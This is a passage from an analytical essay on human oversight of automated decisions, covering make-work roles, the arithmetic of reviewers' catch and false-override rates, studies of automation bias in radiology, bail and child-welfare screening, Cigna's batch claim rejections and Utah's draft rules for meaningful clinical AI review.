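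These surveys cannot identify make-work, because none of them tests what happens when the role is removed. A refuse collector whose manager treats him badly may feel useless, but residents would notice within a fortnight if he stopped coming. The firemen, by contrast, were sure they were needed and could cite many accidents they had prevented, but they could not show that a brakeman would have missed the same hazards.

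### Protecting people openly

Even if a job adds nothing, there may be a good reason not to simply dismiss the person who holds it. Emergency Board No. 154 argued that railways and the public had gained from technical change that the workers had no control over, so both should help to bear its costs. It thought money alone was "not always enough", and wanted displaced men to have a right to education or retraining at the railways' expense. The presidential commission had already proposed paying dismissed firemen up to 60 per cent of their wages for three years.

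Philosophers disagree about whether paid work gives people something that money alone cannot. Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog list four goods of work besides money: becoming excellent at something, contributing to society, belonging to a community and gaining recognition. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, sets out the usual reply, made by John Danaher, that people can find the same goods in hobbies and voluntary work, and would do so more often if they did not have to earn a living. Mark Coeckelbergh adds that if jobs were all that mattered, we should want more illness, since it creates work for nurses.

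Scripter answers that meaning doesn't move so easily from one activity to another. People build an identity over decades in a particular trade, among particular colleagues, so telling a laid-off 55-year-old engineer to take up choral singing may be good advice and still not make up for what he has lost. That seems right, and it is a strong reason to go gently with people who already hold the job, but a much weaker reason to recruit a 20-year-old to replace them when they retire.

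Using make-work to preserve meaning also has a problem. If contributing to society is one of the goods of work, a job that contributes nothing cannot provide it, at least once the holder finds out. He may still have colleagues and a routine, which have some value. But an employer who pays him $40,000 a year to do something useless could pay him the same to stay at home, at no extra cost, and he could go to work if he missed having colleagues. Graeber ended up recommending a basic income, paid to everyone whether they work or not.

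The best argument against relying on direct payments is the political risk that a government will cut them at the next budget. A union that controls a necessary job has bargaining power. Pacific dockworkers got their fund because they could have blocked the introduction of cranes. Workers who give up their jobs before negotiating compensation may get very little, so it isn't irrational for a union to refuse.

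Anyone who protects a job for these legitimate reasons should say so, partly so that the public can compare the cost with that of other ways of helping the same people. Saying so also avoids misleading people about how safe the system is. If a hospital keeps a second reader to protect her job but describes her as a safety check, the first reader may take less care, and managers may put off buying something that would actually catch errors.

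Emergency Board No. 177 sensibly recommended protecting the railways' existing firemen while phasing out their job. Railways would hire no new firemen, and the role would disappear as its holders left or moved to other posts. This kind of attrition is slow and costs money for years, but it eventually ends. Under New Jersey's law, by contrast, there will always be new attendants who need the same protection.

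### Four questions to ask in order

These cases suggest a sequence of questions, but someone first has to write down what the role is supposed to deliver, including a livelihood for its holder if that is part of the purpose. Otherwise, the role's defenders can switch their justification from safety to courtesy to jobs as each one fails.

1. Would the results change without the role?
2. Can the person in it alter the outcome?
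3. Does the reason for having the role require a human?
4. Is there a cheaper substitute?

A removal test directly measures whether results get worse without the person. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, software replaced the second radiologist on most scans. A few months may be enough to test for everyday errors, but rare disasters are much harder to test for. If a controller prevents one serious failure every 10,000 days on average, the chance of seeing no such failure in a year without her is (1 − 1/10,000)^365, or about 96 per cent, so a year without a failure is almost no evidence that her role is unnecessary. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, the company would need about 30,000 days of operation without a controller, which is 82 years at one site or a year at 82 sites. It would be wiser to simulate the failures and compare how the system performs with and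 without her.

Asking whether the person in a role can alter the outcome is easier than running a trial and can make one unnecessary. If a clerk has no authority to refuse an application, or gets the file after the money has been paid, his approval changes nothing. Records may show how often someone in the role has changed a decision, but that number alone can mislead, because a person who never changes anything may be rubber-stamping or may be checking software that was right every time.

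Asking whether a function needs a human exposes arguments that prove only that the function matters. A yard engine needs something to stop it if the driver collapses, and in 1963 the choice was between a fireman and a dead-man control. A criminal defendant who is owed the judgement of a fellow citizen cannot get it from a device. Most cases fall between these two.

The next step is to consider the substitute, which may be another person. The railways replaced most firemen with the brakeman, who was already on board, rather than with a machine. The comparison has to include what the substitute costs and what it takes away from the brakeman's other work. The examples below apply this comparison to a few roles.

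| Role | Would results change? | Can the holder alter them? | Must it be a human? | Cheaper substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer resetting a finished advertisement | No | No | No | Leave it undone |
| Fireman on a diesel freight train in 1963 | Probably little, if others keep lookout | Yes | Yes, for lookout at the time | Brakeman in the cab |
| Fireman on a yard engine without a dead-man control | Yes, if the engineer collapses | Yes | No | Dead-man control |
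| Petrol attendant in New Jersey | Little for most drivers | Yes | Yes, for helping disabled drivers | Attendant on request |
| Juror in a criminal trial | Legitimacy would suffer, whatever happened to accuracy | Yes | Yes, if the legitimacy argument holds | None |

The two firemen show why the questions are better asked about particular posts than about whole occupations. Emergency Board No. 154 made the same point, writing that "safety" and "hardship" are only words until they are applied to an actual situation. It proposed letting a railway leave a fireman's job unfilled when it fell vacant. The union would have five days to protest and would then have to show that this vacancy endangered safety or overloaded the crew. If the two sides could not agree within 15 days, a referee would have another 15 to decide, and a ruling on one typical job would apply to all similar jobs.

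The job would stay vacant in the meantime, so the burden of proof lay with the union. That rule is reasonable when a mistake would do little harm and the railway can put the fireman back. It would be a bad one for a grid controller, whose skills might take years to rebuild.

### A bank's attempt to put numbers on it

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues try to quantify such judgements. Their protocol puts each role through five gates in order, and the first gate it fails determines what happens to it. The first gate requires automation to bring a net benefit of at least 15 per cent. The other four score different risks of automating the role, including loss of resilience, from 0 to 1.

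| Risk score | What goes into it, with weights | If the score is 0.70 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of tacit knowledge | How hard the judgement is to write down (0.40), how hard to rebuild (0.30), how much errors matter (0.30) | Keep the human |
| Loss of resilience | Difficulty of recovery (0.35), new threats and cases passed to humans (0.35), number of dependent automated systems (0.30) | Keep the human |
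| Regulatory exposure | Effect on customers (0.40), legal demands (0.40), cost of bringing a human back (0.20) | AI acts, human supervises |
| Loss of social capital | Customer relationships (0.35), reputation (0.35), staff morale and headcount (0.30) | AI assists, human decides |

A role that passes all five gates then gets a final check for risks that are moderate individually but worrying together. The protocol takes a weighted average of the four scores, with weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.15 in the order of the table. If the average is 0.60 or more, the AI may do the work only under human supervision. For example, a role scoring 0.65 on everything would pass each gate but still require supervision.

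Take invoice entry, where automation would save 50 per cent. The laboratory scores it 0.00 for tacit knowledge, 0.23 for resilience, 0.07 for regulation and 0.13 for social capital. Its average is therefore

0.30 × 0.00 + 0.25 × 0.23 + 0.30 × 0.07 + 0.15 × 0.13 ≈ 0.10

and the protocol would automate it. Sorting out failures in live computer systems gets a different answer. Little of that work depends on tacit knowledge (0.08), but it scores 0.82 for resilience because there is no manual fallback, the bank can tolerate only an hour's interruption and five other automated systems depend on it. The protocol keeps the human.

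Those answers are sensible, and the method usefully makes managers write down their reasons. Two people who enter the same inputs get the same result, and an auditor can later see which input decided it. But the weights and thresholds rest only on agreement among the laboratory's own staff, who also wrote the four stylised profiles used as examples. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a comparison with past automation decisions is under way but has no results, and that nobody has measured whether two analysts would give the same role the same inputs. They also report that the thresholds could rise by at least 14 per cent without changing any of the four outcomes, but that is weak evidence about roles they did not choose.

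Headcount is a stranger input to the formula. A role might score 0.80 on both customer relationships and reputation, with a middling effect on morale. If five people hold it, its social capital score is about 0.64, and the protocol doesn't require a human to keep making the decisions. If 50 people hold it, the score is about 0.79 and the protocol does require one, although each customer gets the same service in both cases. Laying off 50 people is certainly worse than laying off five, but that is a reason to look after them. The protocol instead treats this concern for livelihoods as a finding about risk, and so as a reason to keep humans making the decisions.

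One part of the resilience formula seems to be backwards. A role whose holder detects new kinds of threat scores about 0.17 lower for risk than an otherwise identical role, so the protocol is more likely to recommend automating it. The gate for net benefit can also mislead. If automation would save only 10 per cent, the protocol's verdict is "preserve", so a pointless but cheap job would get the same verdict as a senior engineer whose knowledge nobody could replace.

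The protocol also checks whether a whole process has lost its people one task at a time. It adds up the share of working time that has gone to machines and issues a warning if the share reaches 80 per cent. A process in which the law requires a human at any point never triggers the warning. In the paper's example, a loan application passes through five tasks of equal length. If machines do all five, the warning appears. If the law requires a person to supervise the underwriting, the share falls to exactly 80 per cent, which would normally still trigger the warning, but the legal requirement cancels it.

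The warning will go away even if that person approves every loan unread. It would stay if the bank had instead chosen, without any law requiring it, to employ an excellent underwriter who caught dozens of bad loans a year. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues call the legally required human a defensible recovery point, which assumes that the person in that role can recover something. The protocol collects 40 pieces of information about a role, but not how often its holder has caught a mistake.

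## Do human reviewers catch machine errors?

Reviewers catch some machine errors but also change some correct answers, so a catch rate alone can't show whether their review helps. A radiologist who checks scan software may spot a bleed it missed, but she may also dismiss a bleed it correctly found. Whether patients benefit from her review depends on how often she does each and how often the software is wrong.

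### The arithmetic of review

Let e be the machine's error rate, c the reviewer's catch rate (the share of the machine's errors that she corrects) and f her false override rate (the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly changes). After her review, the share of outputs that are wrong is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term counts the errors she lets through, and the second counts the errors she adds. If all errors do equal harm, her review helps only when

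e > f/(c + f)

Suppose a reviewer catches half of the machine's errors and wrongly changes 2 per cent of its correct outputs. She fixes as many errors as she introduces when the machine's error rate is 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8 per cent.

| Machine's error rate | Errors before review, per 10,000 outputs | Errors she corrects | Correct outputs she spoils | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
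| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 180 | 680 |
| 5% | 500 | 250 | 190 | 440 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 198 | 248 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 200 | 205 |

If the machine is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the reviewer lowers the error rate to 4.4 per cent. If it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, she raises the error rate to about 2.5 per cent, even though she is just as skilled and careful. A hospital that buys better software can therefore turn a useful check into a harmful one without noticing. A reviewer who changed outputs at random would have a catch rate equal to her false override rate, so she would reduce errors only if the machine was wrong more than 50 per cent of the time.

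Machine errors and wrong overrides rarely do equal harm, though. If a machine error does harm A and a wrong override does harm B, the break-even point becomes fB/(cA + fB). Suppose the software's errors are missed bleeds, the radiologist's wrong overrides only cause an unnecessary second scan, and a missed bleed is ten times as bad. Her break-even point falls from 3.8 to 0.4 per cent, so she is well worth having even with the software that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. In a benefits office, suppose the software's errors are small overpayments and a clerk's wrong overrides cut off a family's income. If the wrong overrides are ten times as bad, the break-even point rises to about 29 per cent.

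Most reviewers both miss machine errors and overrule correct outputs. A radiologist may cancel a correct alarm, which is as bad as the software missing a bleed, so a hospital should count each type of mistake separately rather than rely on a single error rate for each reviewer. It should also weigh the benefit of her review against the time it takes, which she could spend treating patients.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

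The formula treats the catch rate as fixed, but it probably falls as machines improve, because people tend to miss more of the errors when errors are rare. This is called the prevalence effect. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to look for particular objects in cluttered pictures, rather like baggage X-rays. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

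Practice doesn't seem to eliminate the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and American airport security officers, and others in which drivers were less likely to notice road hazards that had become rare. Part of the explanation seems to be that people who rarely see a target become more willing to say that nothing is there, which should also make them raise fewer false alarms. Consistent with this, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only remedy that worked in one series of experiments led people to find more rare targets but also to raise more false alarms.

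Both the catch rate and the false override rate are likely to fall as the machine's errors become rarer, and whether review still helps depends on which falls faster. If a machine is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the reviewer catches 70 per cent of its errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if she wrongly overrides fewer than about 7 correct outputs in 1,000. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and she catches half of its errors, the limit drops to about 1 in 2,000, and few people are that consistent at anything they do all day.

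In these experiments, people searched pictures, which is closer to a radiologist's work than to reading a loan application. There are some signs of the same problem in office work. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found that recruiters who worked with a low-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their own performance, an effect that came from the more experienced recruiters. He suggests that people and AI together may sometimes perform best when the AI is worse. Using a worse AI seems a drastic solution, and it would be a poor choice wherever the reviewer is often absent or in a hurry.

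### When the machine answers first

Unlike Wolfe's searchers, a reviewer usually sees an answer before she starts looking. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment that comes close to measuring catch rates directly. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

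The published figures are enough to calculate both of the reviewer's rates. The last column applies the formula to a machine that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases (30 per cent).

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong (catch rate) | False override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 20.3% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18.7% | 36% |
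| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 17.7% | 29% |

The inexperienced radiologists changed right and wrong suggestions at almost the same rate, as someone choosing at random would. Only the very experienced group improved on the suggestions, and only by about one percentage point. Sánchez stresses that the suggestions were fake, that they were wrong far more often than those of real products, and that no patient was at risk. The radiologists might have been more careful in a clinic. But a machine that is wrong on nearly a third of cases should arouse more suspicion than one that is nearly always right.

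When software fails to flag a problem, reviewers can also miss it, even if they would have caught it on their own. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

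Bad advice from AI can mislead even doctors trained in AI literacy. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. One group got the model's normal suggestions, and the other got suggestions with deliberate, clinically serious errors in three of the cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. The training may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

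Some of this has little to do with machines. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. A senior colleague's opinion at the top of the file might therefore mislead a second radiologist as much as software would.

Effort and blame also affect whether reviewers correct a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied American bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions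 30 to 40 per cent more common. She suggests that judges expected less of the blame for a mistake if they had followed a recommendation. If she is right, some reviewers follow the machine because doing so is safer for them, whether or not they believe it.

### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scored each family's risk from 1 to 20. It marked some high-scoring cases for mandatory investigation, which a worker could skip only with a supervisor's approval. A technical fault then made the software miscalculate some scores, often because a database wrongly returned zeros.

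*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw in 11,802 reports with the scores they should have seen. Where the software showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of the families whose score was too low and around 30 per cent of the others. They seem to have chosen well, because after investigation the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest.

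Workers were less good at resisting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They investigated 66 per cent of all the families that the software marked for mandatory investigation, and 57 per cent of those it had marked by mistake. Perhaps workers should be slower to dismiss a false alarm about a child than a false reassurance.

The workers had several advantages that many reviewers lack. They had heard the call, they could look up the records that the software had misread, and they had previously done the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that newer staff, who had always had the score, might not have done as well. The test was also fairly mild, since most of the miscalculated scores were close to the right ones. Because the study compared the workers against a faulty calculation, it can't show that they would improve on the software when it worked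 properly.

### Judges who overrode a working algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested that harder case on bail decisions in a large city on the American east coast between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm estimated the risk that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18 per cent of its recommendations. They overrode about 12 per cent of those to release and more than half of those to detain.

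Mistaken overrides are hard to identify because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues studied a court that assigned judges to cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw defendants of similar risk. How defendants behaved after lenient judges released them helped to show what those detained by strict judges would have done. The researchers could then compare each judge's decisions with those the algorithm would have made at the same release rate.

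On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have done better because of how they used facts the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the worse judges put more on demographic factors such as race. After hearing a case in which someone on bail had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the worse judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and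 algorithms, points out that the study covered only 62 judges. The best tenth is therefore about six people, and what they had in common may be partly due to chance.

Because the comparison holds each judge's release rate fixed, it also gives no credit to a judge who releases more people than the algorithm would because the algorithm's threshold is too strict. A judge can be worse than an algorithm at ranking defendants by risk and still have a better idea of how much risk justifies locking someone up. Early results from the first randomised trial of giving judges a similar score, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), suggest that its recommendations may be harsher than necessary.

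Hotline workers and bail judges faced different kinds of machine error. The workers could check a faulty score against a record that contradicted it, while the judges were predicting how people would behave, which they could not look up in a file. The judges also usually decided before the hearing, from a report that already included the algorithm's scores, and the hearing itself generally lasted less than five minutes. The comparison tentatively suggests that people catch errors best when they have evidence of their own and the error is of a kind that evidence can expose, but the two studies measured success differently.

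### People and AI together, across hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

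The result depended heavily on which of the two was better. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the machine was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One of the experiments shows both patterns with the same design and AI systems of equal accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
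| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This explanation is plausible, but their analysis did not test it. If it is right, reviewers who are worse than the machine at a task may also be poor at judging when to trust it, which is a problem for anyone who wants a human reviewer mainly because the machine has become better than people.

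*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain in the experiments from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to hope that the problem was fading. But when the same three researchers repeated their work for generative AI, they found much the same pattern as in the 2024 analysis as a whole. In *AutoAnalysis*, which drew on 420 papers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report that people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI fell 0.35 short of either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

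They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage, so some of the figures are probably wrong. The results also varied widely between experiments. Combinations did better when people and AI did different parts of a task, which differs from having a person approve a finished answer.

Doctors who consult a machine can do much worse than the machine alone, at least on written cases. Sánchez reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases, some with the language model GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

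### How far the older results carry over

The exact catch rates in these studies shouldn't be applied to today's systems, because GPT-4 came out in 2023 and the scores in Allegheny County and the bail courts came from much simpler statistical models. The findings about human attention are more likely to last, because people still get bored and prefer to avoid extra work. In the 2026 studies by Shi, Xu and their colleagues, crowdworkers using recent language models again rarely corrected the model once they had seen its answer.

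The pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found has probably become more important. As AI systems overtake people at more tasks, more reviewers will be in the same position as the hotel-review checkers. Reviewers may also lose the advantage that the hotline workers had, which was information the software lacked, if software begins to process the calls and the same records.

It is less clear whether modern systems' errors are harder to spot. A reviewer can't examine the reasoning behind a bare risk score of 14, whereas a language model can give its reasons and quote its evidence. In *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more from AI that explained itself, although the 2024 analysis had found no such benefit. Sánchez worries that fluent, confident language makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer, but found no study that tested this directly. Much of the medical evidence may also be a poor guide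 to ordinary practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of language models have used written cases, not live consultations.

Reviewers now often check long pieces of work instead of single answers. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, about how they supervise AI agents that write code. The developers found the agents' code hard to review, and some treated passing automated tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe this as efficient rather than perfect oversight. Relying on the tests may be sensible, but it means a machine does much of the review. Interviews can't show how many errors got through.

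Another recent approach is to have people review only the cases that a machine is likely to get wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. But for reliability to reach 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's.

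The formula shows why the choice of cases to review can matter so much. The reviewer who checked all 10,000 of the machine's outputs raised the number of errors from 100 to 248. If 50 of the original errors were among the machine's 500 least confident outputs, the same reviewer could check only those 500, correct 25 errors and spoil 9 correct outputs, leaving 84 errors. But nobody would then check the more confident outputs, and the 50 errors among them may include the worst ones.

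### 1.2 seconds a claim

All of these studies assume that the reviewer looks at the case. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, were rejecting claims without opening the patients' files. A system called PxDx checked whether the patient's diagnosis was one for which Cigna would cover the test or procedure. If it was not, the system passed the claim to a company doctor to reject, and the doctor could sign off on a whole batch of rejections at once. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

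At that speed, 300,000 rejections take about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to reject fifty claims. Both the catch rate and the false override rate must have been close to zero, so the decisions were about as accurate as the matching list.

Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting technology, not AI, that it checked common, low-cost procedures, and that nobody went without care, since the reviews took place after treatment. This defence is partly fair, because a doctor adds nothing by reading the file if a policy plainly excludes a test. But whether a patient needed a test often depends on facts that aren't in the billing code, and under insurance rules in many states, a doctor is expected to consider those facts before an insurer refuses to pay on medical grounds.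 Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated in its own documents that only about 5 per cent would.

The reports do not show how many of the 300,000 rejections were wrong. They also do not show that the doctors suffered from automation bias, since the company had organised the work so that the doctors did not need to form a view. For the same reason, sending them on a course about AI would have made no difference.

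### Does requiring a reviewer make things worse?

Ben Green surveyed 41 oversight policies and found that people largely cannot do what the policies ask of them. He also argues that requiring human oversight helps governments justify using flawed algorithms. An agency that cannot defend a system's accuracy can point to the official who has the final say, and the vendor can say that the system only gives advice. When the system harms someone, the official nearest to the decision takes the blame, although she had little chance of preventing the harm.

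Most of the policies Green examined took one of three approaches. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, which an agency can get round by adding a person who does very little. Others required that a person be able to override the algorithm, even though people often override badly. The most demanding required meaningful oversight, supported by explanations or training, but Green found little evidence that this works. His pessimism is based partly on his own laboratory research with Yiling Chen. As *Man and machine* reports, they found in 2019 that people with an algorithm's advice made better predictions than people without it, but worse ones than the algorithm.

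Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then examine the plan and reject it.

One objection to Green is that he is too pessimistic about people. Allegheny County's hotline workers did correct many of the software's mistakes, and a few of the judges outperformed their algorithm. Oversight can therefore work, but this does little to weaken Green's proposal, because an agency with evidence like Allegheny's could present it and keep using its system. The legal scholar Johann Laux offers another reply in a 2024 paper. He accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and would design oversight on the assumption that they need watching too, for example by making them give reasons and decide in groups.

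Crootof and colleagues argue that catching errors is only one reason to have a person in the process. An official who hears a claimant's story may be treating her with respect, even if he never improves on the algorithm's answer. But Green's argument still applies if the agency has told the public that the official is there to catch mistakes.

The hardest question for Green is what agencies would do if human review were not required. He assumes that the promise of a human reviewer makes it easier to adopt bad systems. But Michigan's unemployment agency made fully automated fraud accusations, which were wrong about twice as often as those in which a person took part. That rough comparison suggests that removing the reviewer can leave people worse off while the flawed system stays in place. Nobody seems to have measured whether agencies that cannot promise human review buy fewer algorithms,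 so this half of Green's argument rests on plausible reasoning and examples. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) raises the same concern that organisations can keep nominal oversight after losing the ability to scrutinise a machine's recommendations, but it is a perspective piece without new data.

The Cigna case supports both sides. The doctors' signatures let Cigna present a matching list as medical review, which is the kind of cover Green describes. But the expectation that a doctor would look at each claim also gave patients and reporters a standard to hold the company to, and Cigna would hardly have been more careful without it. Green wrote about governments, but his burden of proof would also suit insurers. It would keep the requirement for a reviewer and add a duty to show what the reviewer catches.

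## What must a role contain for the judgement to be real?

Meaningful review requires time, authority, information and competence. A reviewer also needs protection from punishment when she disagrees, and at least some of her information has to come from a source other than the machine. Having more of one does not make up for lacking another. Cigna's doctors had medical licences and the authority to decide claims, but at 1.2 seconds a claim they had no time to form a view.

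Tests of human oversight could range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Where mistakes are serious, inspectors need experiments, because they can use a checklist to confirm that an override button exists but not that anyone would press it.

### The five parts

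If a reviewer's rejection only adds a note to the file, the machine has made the decision. To check her authority, inspectors could count how many of her last fifty rejections took effect in time and how many a manager reversed. They should also watch her try to stop the system, preferably on a night shift, when the only person with the password may be unavailable.

Allegheny County's hotline workers could resist wrong scores partly because they had heard the call and could look up the records. A reviewer who sees only the machine's summary can check little more than whether it is internally consistent, and a language model's summary usually is. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between having information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. A blood result three screens away is available to the reviewer, but she may well not notice it. Inspectors could test whether she has independent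 information by hiding the machine's answer in thirty cases and asking her to decide from whatever else is on her screen.

Any reviewer can fail for lack of time. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. Its software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but warned the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before it, roughly a human reaction time. The driver was looking down, and a more attentive one might have seen the pedestrian without a warning. But the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, and the driver's job was to hover over the controls without touching them. Few people can stay attentive for long while doing that.

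For ordinary review, inspectors could time competent people doing the task without the machine and compare those times with the reviewer's logs. They need to see the whole spread of review times because an average can mislead. Someone who spends ten minutes on each of five cases and two seconds on each of the other 95 averages about 32 seconds per case.

A reviewer must be competent at the task and understand the machine's particular weaknesses. A licence is weak evidence of either, since the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment changed right and wrong suggestions at almost the same rate. Testing reviewers on cases with known answers, including some that the machine got wrong, directly measures how often they catch its errors and how often they override it when it is right.

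The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the length an algorithm predicted. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. The company replied that the algorithm was only a guide, but if staff can lose their jobs for departing from a guide, it works much like an order. Inspectors should look for agreement targets and compare the pay, promotion and disciplinary records of reviewers who disagree often with those of reviewers who rarely do. They should also compare the work involved in agreeing and disagreeing. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a ten-minute form, each disagreement makes it harder for a reviewer to meet a daily quota.

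### Utah's definition of meaningful review

On 24 November 2026 Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted draft legislation that tries to define real review for medicine. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that the draft is for the 2027 session, has no bill number yet and remains open to comment. It sorts clinical AI into three classes according to how far the software can go by itself:

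- Assistive systems write draft notes or propose diagnoses, but nothing happens to the patient until a licensed professional makes an "affirmative decision".
- Directive systems act first and a professional reviews the action afterwards, within limits that an approved protocol sets out in writing.
- Integrated autonomous systems make diagnoses, give treatment or write prescriptions with no meaningful review at all.

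A review is meaningful only if a licensed professional judges "the specific output for the specific individual" while there is still time to keep it from the patient, and has the power to alter or refuse it. The draft rules out five practices:

1. spot-checking some outputs and not others
2. looking at an output only once the patient has already received it
3. checking nothing except that the software ran or the paperwork is complete
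4. letting outputs take effect by default, with the clinician free to step in
5. review by a clinician whose workload, time or information doesn't allow her to judge each output properly

The fourth exclusion follows Baum and Laux's distinction between being in the loop and being on it. The fifth is the most valuable, because it would disqualify a doctor like Cigna's even if she looked at every claim before signing. It will also be the hardest to enforce, because it doesn't specify how many outputs are too many. A hospital and an inspector could disagree about that for years unless somebody measures how accuracy changes with workload.

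The boundary between the classes also seems unclear. An exhausted clinician who clicks "approve" 400 times has arguably made 400 affirmative decisions, which makes the system look assistive. But none of those decisions involved a meaningful review, which makes it look autonomous. The classification matters because directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, with regular audits. The sensible reading is that a system counts as assistive only if the review is meaningful, and the legislature could easily add that requirement.

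The definition of meaningful review would exclude the later phases of two of Utah's own pilots. In the first, Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. A physician must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the system prescribes by itself and physicians check a random sample of about 10 per cent, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The second pilot, August AI, will move from review before a refill reaches the patient to review afterwards, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The draft would still permit such systems under an agreement with the state, but nobody could claim that a clinician reviews their every output.

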